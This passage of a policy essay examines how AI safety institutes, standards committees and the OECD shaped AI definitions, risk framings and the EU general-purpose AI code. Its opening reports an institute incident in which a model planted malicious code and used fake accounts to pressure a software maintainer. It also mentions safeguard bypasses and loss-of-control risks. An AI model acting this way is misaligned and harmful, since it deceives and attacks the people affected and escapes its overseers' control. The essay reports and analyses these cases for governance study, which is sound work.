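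In October the institute published a fuller account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, with findings that a company would not want a government to publish about its product. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had tried to plant malicious code, had also created fake accounts to pressure the software project's maintainer. When the researchers replayed the scenario, the model did not attack less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, though it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately.

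However, this is an imperfect test of independence. The attack had reached people outside the institute, which would have made it hard to keep secret, and the institute also had to explain its own part in it. Anthropic did not dispute the seriousness of what happened, and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment. A harder test would be a finding that a developer rejected and that only the institute knew about.

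Findings about a model's abilities are even more ambiguous. Constantin reports that two OpenAI tools defeated the institute's most difficult hacking test in only five hours. This result is both a warning to governments and a striking advertisement for the tools.

Official announcements can sound gentler than the results they report. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release from December 2025, puts the finding that testers could bypass the safeguards of every system in the same sentence as praise for "huge strides". The praise had some basis, since the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Without an earlier draft, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone softened the wording, or for whose benefit.

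Defenders of the institutes also argue that governments have no realistic alternative to hiring from AI companies and working with them. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding paper, argued that governments could regulate AI effectively only if they understood it better, and that companies' own safety research followed no common standard. Few people outside the companies have trained or tested the largest models. An institute that refused to hire from companies or work with them would still depend on them, because it would have to take their word for what their models could do. NIST similarly had to take the NSA's word when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG.

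### Possible remedies

**A legal right of access** would address the risk that companies refuse to provide their models for testing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of such a power among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, along with the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) proposes a regulator for the most advanced AI. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, from the Tony Blair Institute, argues that turning UK AISI into a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. A separate regulator could instead demand the models and ask UK AISI to test them.

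The EU has adopted a version of this remedy. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it, and can fine a provider that refuses. But the power is designed for supervising models on the EU market, so it does not replace the early access that companies voluntarily give UK AISI.

Britain took a smaller step on 19 October 2026, when the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith reports that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems and require them to run their own tests. It would cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. The details would follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI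 cyber threats*. The amendment is much narrower than the general duty that Reynolds rejected seven weeks later. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, maintains that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

A British law would have limited force if a foreign government told its companies not to cooperate. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before releasing its two most advanced models to foreigners, and the company had to switch them off for everyone until July. In response, a University of Surrey paper recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts.

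Legal access would also do little about expertise capture, because a company can hand over a model and still be the only organisation that knows how to test it well. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society and funding AI researchers independently of the industry. Britain has made considerable progress on the first by creating UK AISI, though some of the institute's staff came from the companies.

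**Cooling-off periods** make people wait before they move between an institute and a company. British civil servants may already need permission to take a new job, and that permission can come with a waiting period. American law restricts former senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year. Neither rule was written for AI testing, and the American one would not stop an evaluator from taking a research job at a laboratory the week after leaving. A long ban would discourage the specialists the institutes most need, especially since UK AISI already pays less than private employers. Barring new recruits from assessing their former employer's models and making them sell any shares in it would discourage fewer of them.

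Changing who writes the standards would be harder. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports that Karen Yeung and a colleague, Shaw, argue that the Commission should take charge of politically contested digital standards itself, as common specifications. The Commission already has this power under the AI Act, but only as a fallback. Using it routinely would give elected governments more control, but the Commission would still have to find people who understood the technology, many of whom would work for the same companies.

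Without any new law, institutes and standards committees could publish the comments that companies make on their drafts and the changes that followed, withholding only details that would help an attacker. Outsiders could then check directly whether findings were softened, instead of inferring it from who attended the meetings.

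## How definitions of AI and of risk enter rules

An adviser can shape a rule before anyone argues over its wording, so some influence would stay hidden even if standards committees published every company's comments. For example, a committee that wants to protect hospitals from hackers will write a different standard from one that wants to protect patients from wrong diagnoses, even if the same experts sit on both.

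Framing means choosing what counts as the problem, who may suffer harm and what kind of remedy fits. An institute that examines a program for ranking job applicants might treat it as a security problem, because an attacker could steal the applicants' CVs, or as a discrimination problem, because the program could mark women down. Both reports could be accurate and impartial, but the first would lead to rules on encryption and the second to rules on comparing men's and women's scores.

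A factual error is easier to deal with than a disputed framing. If a report wrongly states that the program gives equally qualified men and women the same scores, a better test will settle the matter. An adviser is biased if they lean towards conclusions that suit someone, for example by testing the program only on jobs where it does well. Other evaluators can expose that by repeating the work with a fairer sample. But no test can prove that security was the wrong subject to study, so people who object to a framing have to argue about what matters. An adviser may also choose a framing out of bias.

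### The argument that institutes import framings

The claim that expert advisers bring their own framings into law rests on four premises:

1. The institute holds a framing that differs from those of the other people involved.
2. The framing reaches the drafters while they can still change the text.
3. The adopted text contains that framing.
4. Without the institute, the text would have framed the matter differently.

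The fourth premise is usually the weakest. Governments tend to consult institutes whose outlook they already share, and drafters can often get the same idea from universities, companies or other governments. If the first premise is false, the fourth probably is too, because a framing that everyone already held would have entered the rule anyway.

### The OECD's definition of an AI system

An AI law applies only to products that meet its definition of AI. The most widely copied definition comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which revised it on 8 November 2023. A legal news item, *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the EU was expected to use the new wording in its own law.

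Three people signed the OECD's public explanation of the change: Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Karine Perset, who worked for the OECD; and Marko Grobelnik, a researcher at the Jožef Stefan Institute, a public research institute in Slovenia.

Grobelnik had unusually good access to the people writing international rules. The OECD's speaker profile, *Marko Grobelnik*, lists him as representing Slovenia in the OECD's network of AI experts and in CAHAI, the committee that did the preparatory work for the Council of Europe's treaty. The Jožef Stefan Institute is also the core technical partner of the OECD's online observatory of AI policy. But the OECD's member countries had to approve the wording, so the experts did not decide it.

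The table compares the OECD's two definitions with those in the EU AI Act and the Framework Convention.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Framework Convention, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "Human-defined" | "Explicit or implicit" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| How the system works | It makes its outputs | It "infers" from its input how to generate them | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
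| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Autonomy | "Designed to operate with varying levels" of it | Systems "vary in their levels" of it | As OECD 2019 | As OECD 2023 |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | Absent | Systems vary in it | Systems "may exhibit" it | As OECD 2023 |

The OECD clearly influenced the treaty's definition of AI. In January 2023, the draft treaty defined AI as algorithmic systems that use statistics or other mathematics for tasks associated with human intelligence, and that assist or replace human judgement. The draft of 18 December 2023, less than six weeks after the OECD's decision, contained the new OECD definition almost word for word. The adopted treaty kept it, and the explanatory report credits the OECD. The negotiators already had a different definition, so they probably would not have arrived at the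 OECD's wording by themselves.

The earlier draft described AI by its relation to a human decision-maker, such as an official deciding on a benefit claim. The new wording, from the OECD's definition, describes a machine that pursues objectives and affects its surroundings.

That second description is much older than the 2023 revision. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and other organisations and traced most of the standards and regulatory definitions to the OECD. The OECD's expert group had adapted its 2019 account from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which describes AI as agents that perceive an environment and act on it.

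### What the new wording includes and excludes

A program that rejects every job applicant with less than three years' experience arguably counted as AI under the OECD's 2019 wording, because it makes decisions for an objective that people have defined. It does not count under the AI Act, which requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs. The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people.

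The phrase "implicit objectives" has the opposite effect. A program might learn from ten years of an employer's hiring decisions which candidates to prefer, without anyone writing down what it should look for. The new wording clearly covers that program, whereas its maker could have argued that the 2019 wording did not.

Institutions can interpret the same definition of AI differently. An OECD post on the definition uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as an example of a hand-built AI system. Engineers gave it the rules of chess, but its good moves came largely from reasoning about how a game might continue. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, however, exclude from the definition a chess program that searches ahead and rates positions by fixed rules, which is much how Deep Blue worked. The guidelines are not binding, and a court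 could disagree with them, but they suggest that the EU interprets the OECD's wording more narrowly than the OECD does.

### Borrowing in both directions

It is harder to say who influenced whom between the OECD and the EU. The Act's recitals call for a definition "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI", as gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) points out. But several of the OECD's additions had already appeared in EU drafts:

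- "content" was among the outputs in the Commission's proposal of April 2021;
- "infers" was in the member states' negotiating position of December 2022;
- "explicit or implicit objectives" was in the European Parliament's position of June 2023.

Some of this wording may have come from OECD drafts already circulating among governments. The OECD (2024), in turn, acknowledged in its explanatory memorandum that it had revised its definition partly to support alignment with work under way in the EU. Sun and colleagues call this a "bidirectional feedback loop".

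"Adaptiveness after deployment" is the best candidate for an OECD contribution to the Act, since none of those three EU texts included it in their definitions. But Britain, an OECD member, had defined AI by its "adaptivity" and "autonomy" in a March 2023 white paper, so this idea may also have come from a government.

The case for the Jožef Stefan Institute's influence is therefore incomplete, because the first and fourth premises remain unproved. Its researcher had access, and the rules adopted the definition that the researcher helped to explain. But nothing in the public record shows that any part of the definition came from the institute, and a standard textbook already described AI in the same way.

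The definition probably spread partly because governments had already agreed to it. *AI Regulation*, a set of slides by Grobelnik, called the 2019 version "the only AI definition politically approved by 44 countries". A negotiator who proposes an agreed text does not have to defend each word again. Even so, ETSI's AI security standard uses the ISO and IEC definition, in which people still define the objectives.

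#### Gaps in the borrowed definition

Copying the OECD's work also spread its weaknesses. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, the trained components inside the systems. The OECD described a model in 2022 as a representation of a system's environment, and in 2024 as a core component that produces outputs. The AI Act places separate duties on model providers and system providers, but the only models it defines are general-purpose ones.

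The boundary between an AI model and the system built on it matters when deciding who is responsible for harm. Suppose a small firm builds a job-ranking program on a large company's language model and adds its own instructions and filters. If the program discriminates, the two firms may disagree about which part caused it. A Chinese court faced a similar question over AlienChat, a chatbot app that produced obscene material. It held the app's developers responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because it found that the components the developers had added led the model to produce the material. Sun and colleagues propose that "model" should mean the trained parameters and their architecture, and that "system" should include everything else, such as the interface.

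### Two meanings of risk

ISO's general standard on risk management, ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", according to *Risk*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways. The effect can be good or bad. The objectives are normally an organisation's, and ISO's *Risk management — Vocabulary* (2022) limits its terms to the management of "risks faced by organizations". ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's 2023 guidance on AI risk, follows this approach.

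The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The harms that matter most for high-risk systems are those to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination.

The disagreement over how to define risk also exists within ISO, which has one tradition for managing organisations and another for making safe products. SC 42 used the first for its AI guidance, while the EU wrote the AI Act as a product law. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), a set of slides from a May 2024 webinar, notes that the Act's definition of risk matches the one in ISO Guide 51, which covers safety in standards.

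#### A job-ranking program under both definitions

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications a year and uses a program to rank them. The program marks people down for employment gaps. Two hundred of the applicants, mostly women, have gaps because they were looking after children.

Using ISO 31000's definition, the employer asks how the program might affect its own objectives, such as filling jobs quickly and cheaply. It expects the program to save €200,000 a year. It also estimates a 5% chance each year of losing a discrimination case that would cost €1 million, which averages €50,000 a year. The calculation takes the 200 applicants into account only through the chance that one of them sues. On these figures, the employer could reasonably record the program as a risk worth taking.

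The AI Act directs the program's provider to start with the applicants. The harm is that a qualified woman loses a fair chance of a job because she raised a child, and the provider must estimate how likely and how serious that is. The employer's savings do not cancel it out. The Act also sets an order for the remedies:

1. The provider first removes or reduces the risk through design, as far as is technically feasible, for instance by making the program ignore employment gaps.
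2. It then controls what remains, perhaps by having a recruiter review low-ranked applicants.
3. Finally, it gives the employer the information and, where appropriate, the training to use the program safely.

The provider must also test the program before selling it, using measures and thresholds that it has chosen in advance.

An organisation's objectives under ISO's guidance need not be selfish. A note in ISO's earlier risk vocabulary, which InterPARES Trust reproduces, mentions health, safety and environmental goals, and ISO/IEC 23894 lists fairness as a possible objective. An employer that made fair treatment an objective could follow the ISO guidance and fix the program. But the guidance lets the organisation choose whether to adopt that objective, whereas the AI Act does not leave that choice to the organisation.

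### The Joint Research Centre's advice

The European Commission wants new European standards only where international ones do not fit the AI Act, according to its *General FAQ*. European standards writers therefore had good reason to adopt SC 42's work, which would have saved them years of drafting. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, examined whether that work was good enough.

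The centre had begun mapping AI standards against the proposed Act by 2021 (Nativi and De Nigris, *AI Watch*). Two years later, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) compared the Act's requirements with the standards that the European committee, JTC 21, was considering. It found that the international standards covered the requirements only partially, and it suggested specific additions to the scope of future European standards, which made the report easier for the committee to use.

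At the 2024 webinar, Josep Soler Garrido of the JRC said that the objectives and terms of the ISO/IEC risk guidance and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, including the definition of risk, did not match the Act's. He said the two standards also dealt mainly with organisations rather than products, contained more guidance than requirements, and left technical gaps.

The Joint Research Centre's October 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, argued that existing international work tended to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act's standards had to address risks to individuals. It added that a document containing only guidance could not give companies a presumption of conformity. This second objection would have ruled out ISO/IEC 23894, which contains only guidance, even if its definition of risk had suited the Act.

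### What the committee did next

JTC 21 accepted some of ISO's work. ISO/IEC 23894 became a European standard in February 2024, as the British edition, BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2024), shows. European companies can follow the standard, but doing so does not create a presumption that they comply with the Act.

The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards, had decided to write its own standards on risk management and trustworthiness rather than develop them jointly with ISO and IEC, because of "the specificities of the European context". The committee continued to work with SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, on other subjects, such as how AI systems should log events, where the two sides could more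 easily agree on the purpose.

The resulting draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for national comment in May 2026. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its scope states that it "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". ISO describes its own approach as managing risk in almost those words, so the drafters evidently excluded that approach deliberately.

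An earlier description of the project was less strict. *AI Risk Management*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body, included effects on "individuals, organisations, market and society". In February 2026, the ETUC reported in its newsletter that the committee had sent a finished draft to the Commission and that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The timing suggests that the Commission's review may have prompted the change, but the ETUC did not say who asked for it.

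The draft technical standard still borrows heavily from ISO's product-safety tradition. Its definition of a risk management file comes from ISO 14971, the standard on risks from medical devices, and it has an annex about ISO 31000. It takes its definition of an AI system from the AI Act, whose wording came from the OECD, but changes "may" to "can".

The draft specifies whose harm counts but, like NIST's AI RMF, lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. The draft does require them to set objective criteria.

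After the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the committee also wrote its own standard on quality management. The draft failed its first national vote in January 2026 because too few countries voted for it and they represented too small a share of the population. It received 1,288 comments. Meanwhile, ISO/IEC 42001 was going through a separate procedure to become a European standard, though as a European standard it would not support compliance with the Act.

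### How an institute can block a framing

The JRC helped to keep the organisational idea of risk out of the standards that will carry legal weight in Europe, whereas the four-premise argument is about bringing a framing into a rule. Such influence is easy to miss because its main result is that the final text leaves something out. A researcher who looked only for JRC wording in the European draft could conclude that the centre had achieved very little.

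There is good evidence for the first three steps of this version of the argument. The JRC identified the conflict, its advice was available before the committee chose its course, and the draft reflects that advice. The last step is again the weakest. Even without the JRC, the Act would have defined risk as harm, and the Commission could have refused to recognise a standard that used another definition. Commission officials also attend JTC 21's meetings as advisers, although they do not draft its standards. The committee would therefore probably have had to abandon the ISO approach eventually. The JRC most likely helped it do so earlier and with a clearer list of what was missing.

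The centre's view was also not fully separate from the Commission's. Tatjana Evas co-wrote the 2023 analysis, and at the 2024 webinar she presented the Act's approach to risk on behalf of the Commission department in charge of the Act. The JRC's reports carry a notice that they do not represent Commission policy, but a standards writer would have been unwise to ignore them.

Blocking the ISO approach also caused a delay. SC 42 published its risk guidance in February 2023, but the European replacement was still a draft in autumn 2026. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that Germany was accepting comments on it until 11 November. Companies that sell in several regions may eventually have to keep separate risk records for their own management and for EU law.

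Few other institutes could have the same effect, because standards writers had a practical reason to listen to the Commission's own scientists.

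## Whether institutes brought catastrophic risk into binding rules

Governments set up the AI safety institutes largely to study disasters that the most capable models might cause, such as an epidemic started with a chatbot's help. European regulation now addresses that concern in the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission published in July 2025. If the institutes brought this about, they have had more influence than their lack of formal power suggests.

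The code combines a list of dangers with a procedure in which a developer decides in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous, tests for them, and acts if the model has them. The two have separate histories, and both began before any government opened a safety institute.

### How danger thresholds work

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, shows in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) how a developer might prepare for the risk that its next model could help criminals break into computers. In this example, the model crosses the risk threshold if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

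Before developing such a model, the company must be able to protect it from most thieves. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want to use its advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that these safeguards may not be enough and that other companies may prefer different ones.

People who disagree about how soon a dangerous model will arrive can still agree on what to do if one does. But this requires a threshold for when to act, and in practice the company developing the model has chosen it.

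### From METR's proposal to the Seoul summit

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Anthropic issued that policy and credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with inspiring its approach.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine safety processes for developers. The first is METR's idea, under the name "responsible capability scaling". The government published the paper on 27 October, just before its AI summit at Bletchley Park. It called the list a "potential menu" rather than policy, and said it had worked with research institutes, companies and civil society. The government launched UK AISI a few days later, so the paper was not the institute's work, although staff of the taskforce that became the institute may have helped.

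At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. The full text, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires each company to set thresholds and publish a safety framework. At the same summit, 27 governments promised to produce shared thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, these were to cover models that could help build biological and chemical weapons. The governments had not produced them by the Paris summit.

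| Text | Threshold | What the developer does | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Safety levels tied to a model's dangerous abilities | Pauses training or delays release if its safeguards are not ready | Anthropic, drawing on METR's proposal |
| UK paper, October 2023 | "Risk thresholds" that "limit the level of acceptable risk" | Makes "preparations to pause" | The British government, after consulting others |
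| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The point at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless mitigated | In the extreme, does not "develop or deploy a model or system at all" | The text names no authors |
| EU code, July 2025 | Measurable "systemic risk tiers" | Will "only proceed" if the risks are acceptable | Nine experts whom the EU AI Office appointed |

The commitment became firmer at each stage after the British paper. Developers first had to prepare for a pause, then promised not to release a model in extreme cases, and finally had to justify every decision to go ahead.

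The wording of the EU's draft code is good evidence that its drafters used the Seoul commitments. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) asks companies to define a level of risk that they would consider "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". This closely follows the wording of the Seoul commitments, which many of the companies that the code would cover had already accepted.

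Twenty companies had accepted the Seoul commitments by December 2025, but only 12 had published a policy, according to METR's comparison of company policies. Nine of the 12 policies set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. METR found no capability thresholds in the policies of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. These proportions overstate adoption across the industry because METR's sample leaves out companies that published nothing.

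### Who drafted the EU code

The AI Office ran the drafting and chose the chairs who led it. The process had nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that develop the models also had separate workshops with the chairs. The office invited public bodies from around the world that work on these models' risks to attend as observers.

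| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2. Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3. Technical mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4. Governance | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

Groups 2, 3 and 4 wrote the chapter on safety and security. As an adviser to the British science secretary, Rajkumar had helped set up UK AISI. Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, was already leading an international scientific report, and Privitera was one of the report's lead writers. UK AISI provided the secretariat for that report. All of them worked on the code as individuals. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states that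 the AI Office selected the chairs for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests.

The chairs also intended from the start to use the institutes' work. In their first draft, they promised to take account of "standards or metrics developed by AI Safety Institutes", because the AI Act required them to consider international approaches. The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, refers to the Network by its former name. It requires companies to consider relevant information from the Network when they identify risks, but only if the AI Office has endorsed the Network for that purpose.

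### The four specified risks

Under the final code, every company that signs the safety chapter must assess four systemic risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: a model might make it much easier for someone to carry out an attack, for instance by helping a novice grow a dangerous virus.
- Loss of control: people might become unable to direct, change or shut down a model reliably, perhaps because it deceives them or copies itself elsewhere.
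- Cyber offence: a model might enable large, sophisticated attacks, such as by finding and exploiting flaws in the software of a power grid.
- Harmful manipulation: a model might distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, for example through long personalised conversations with voters.

For each of these, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explains which risks it would accept. It also leaves a safety margin in case tests missed some of the model's abilities. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and reassess the model, and it may have to restrict or withdraw it.

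The code also gives a long list of other risks for companies to consider, including discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and concentration of power. A company needs to analyse one of these further only if it concludes that the risk is systemic. To be systemic, a risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely.

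A company could therefore decide that its model discriminates against women but take no further action under this chapter because much weaker models do so too, but it could not dismiss cyber offence for that reason.

### How binding the code is

The code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The article does not require thresholds or specify when a company must stop. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by the think tank interface, points out that this connection to law distinguishes the code from the Seoul commitments.

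The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must satisfy Article 55 by other means.

The duties took effect in August 2025. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reported that the AI Office could enforce them a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. The duties may eventually apply to more providers than the 5 to 15 or so that the chairs assumed. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to adjust the rule.

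California has gone further by legally requiring thresholds. METR quotes the state's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. The law still lets the companies choose the thresholds.

### Where the list of risks came from

Recital 110 of the AI Act lists a broader set of risks than the code's four. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, legislators included weapons, hacking, loss of control and self-replicating models, but also discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy. They credited the list to "international approaches" without naming any.

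The recital's wording suggests that it drew on a code of conduct the G7 governments published on 30 October 2023. The recital warns of a chain reaction that could affect "an entire domain activity", an odd phrase that also appears in the code. Much of the code's list of risks closely follows promises that the White House had obtained from seven American AI companies in July 2023. All three texts mention models that make copies of themselves, and all three describe the cyber danger as "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use".

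So the US government and the companies had settled much of the list more than three months before Britain opened its institute. The table shows how later texts treat five of the risks and how many company policies cover each one, based on METR's summaries.

| Risk | UK paper, 2023 | Recital 110, 2024 | First EU draft, 2024 | Final EU code, 2025 | Company policies, 2025 (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
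| Chemical, biological and similar weapons | Included | Included | Compulsory | Compulsory | 11 |
| Hacking | Included | Included | Compulsory | Compulsory | 11 |
| Loss of control, including automated AI research | Included | Included | Compulsory, as two risks | Compulsory, as one risk | 8 |
| Manipulation | Included | As disinformation | Compulsory | Compulsory | 2 |
| Discrimination | Included | Included | Compulsory | Companies decide whether it is systemic | 2 |

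Discrimination was on every list until the third draft, in March 2025, when the chairs moved it to an optional one. They argued that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws dealt with it better. They also read the Act's definition of systemic risk strictly, and that definition covers only risks specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. UK AISI had dropped bias from its own work in February 2025, but there is no public evidence that this affected the chairs.

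### The International AI Safety Report

UK AISI may also have reached the drafters through the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments at the Bletchley Park summit supported creating a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, and the British government asked Bengio to chair it. The report's mandate is to summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them, without recommending policies. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated experts to an advisory panel, and UK AISI supplied the secretariat. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

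The interim report appeared days before the Seoul commitments and seven months after the British paper on thresholds, so it cannot have been the source of the idea, though it may have made it more credible. Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor reported. Within months, he was helping to write the EU code.

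The full report, published between the code's second and third drafts, covers weapons, hacking and loss of control, but also bias, job losses, market concentration, privacy and environmental damage. If the chairs had copied its contents, the code's compulsory list would have grown, so the report does not account for why the list became so short.

The code's section on the four risks refers to international approaches but does not name the report. Critics of the code did cite the report. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the report recognises risks to privacy and the environment as systemic.

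This argument is weaker than it looks because the two texts use "systemic" differently. The report uses it for broad effects of AI's spread through society, whereas the AI Act uses it only for risks specific to the most capable models. Still, the report gave some official scientific support to people who wanted a longer list, which one would not expect if UK AISI had used its secretariat to promote a narrow view of risk.

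### Who supplied the idea

The argument that institutes bring their framing of risk into rules has four premises, and two are well supported here. People with close ties to UK AISI helped write the code, and the final text prioritizes the kinds of danger the institute studies.

The other two are much weaker. The institute's framing was not distinctive, because METR, several companies and the White House had adopted it earlier. The code would probably have contained danger thresholds even without UK AISI, since the drafters could have taken them from company policies or the Seoul commitments.

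The British government has a better claim than its institute to have brought catastrophic risk into binding rules. Within eight months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, the government had helped persuade 16 companies, including firms in China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, to agree to set thresholds for severe risks. Some would probably have written policies anyway, but the Seoul summit gave them a common text and a deadline. The EU's drafters could then ask for something that many companies had already promised.

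The procedure most likely came from companies and METR. Companies may also have influenced the choice of risks. Only two of the 12 policies that METR compared cover discrimination, so a code that made covering it optional suited most companies' existing practice. Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* blamed the change on pressure from corporate interests, which would make it a case of capture. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, later said that model providers had "obtained important concessions" in the final code, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

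Company policies shaped the European code, but the code departs from them in places and is now influencing them. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks. Three months later, the code made tracking harmful manipulation compulsory. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own policy that September. METR's example framework takes most of its provisions from the code and marks which ones.

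Legislators supplied the legal definition that made a short list possible, but the chairs seem to have been mainly responsible for giving four risks priority. The Act's lead negotiators even wrote to the Commission to object to the chairs' interpretation. They argued that a risk could also be systemic because so many people used a model, even if the risk did not come from the model's most advanced abilities.

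The chairs' backgrounds fit Haas's idea of an epistemic community better than an explanation based on any one institute. Several had moved between universities, non-profits and government, and they could have brought the same concerns to Brussels even if UK AISI had never existed. The institute gave some members of this community a public role and supplied test results that supported their concerns.

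### The dispute over catastrophic and present harms

Critics think the focus on catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Their case is strongest on discrimination, because the AI Act names it in recital 110 and includes fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk. The third draft required companies to set limits that a model must not cross, but only for the compulsory risks, which did not include discrimination. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks the company had selected, so they had no duty to point out if it had ignored bias.

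CDT also disputed the chairs' claim that other laws fill the gap. Under the Act, a small firm that builds a job-ranking program on a large company's model must manage the risk of discrimination, but only as far as it can through its program's design or by giving users information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, the firm may be unable to remove it, and the large company may never have looked for it. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes stronger duties on fundamental rights, but they apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

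Discrimination may be related to advanced abilities. CDT cited research that found larger models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. If that pattern holds for the most capable models, discrimination could meet even the chairs' strict definition.

In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a coalition of campaign groups objected to the downgrading of fundamental rights and of protections against child sexual abuse material. The protests had some effect, and the final code requires companies to draw on these subjects when they list possible risks. But it keeps the condition that a risk must be specific to advanced abilities, so a company can still rule these subjects out early.

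The code covers labour even less. Its examples include economic security but not unemployment or working conditions, and none of the threat models that METR summarises covers job losses. Concentration of power is among the examples, but some critics think the code could increase it. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, argued in its *EU AI Act* that the selected risks would exclude smaller developers and researchers, who might struggle to afford the assessments. Hugging Face's business depends on such developers, but the cost is a real concern if the rules come to cover hundreds of models.

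Defenders of the catastrophic framing can point to measurements. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, UK AISI reports steep growth in several dangerous abilities:

- Models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024.
- The length of the hacking tasks they could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months.
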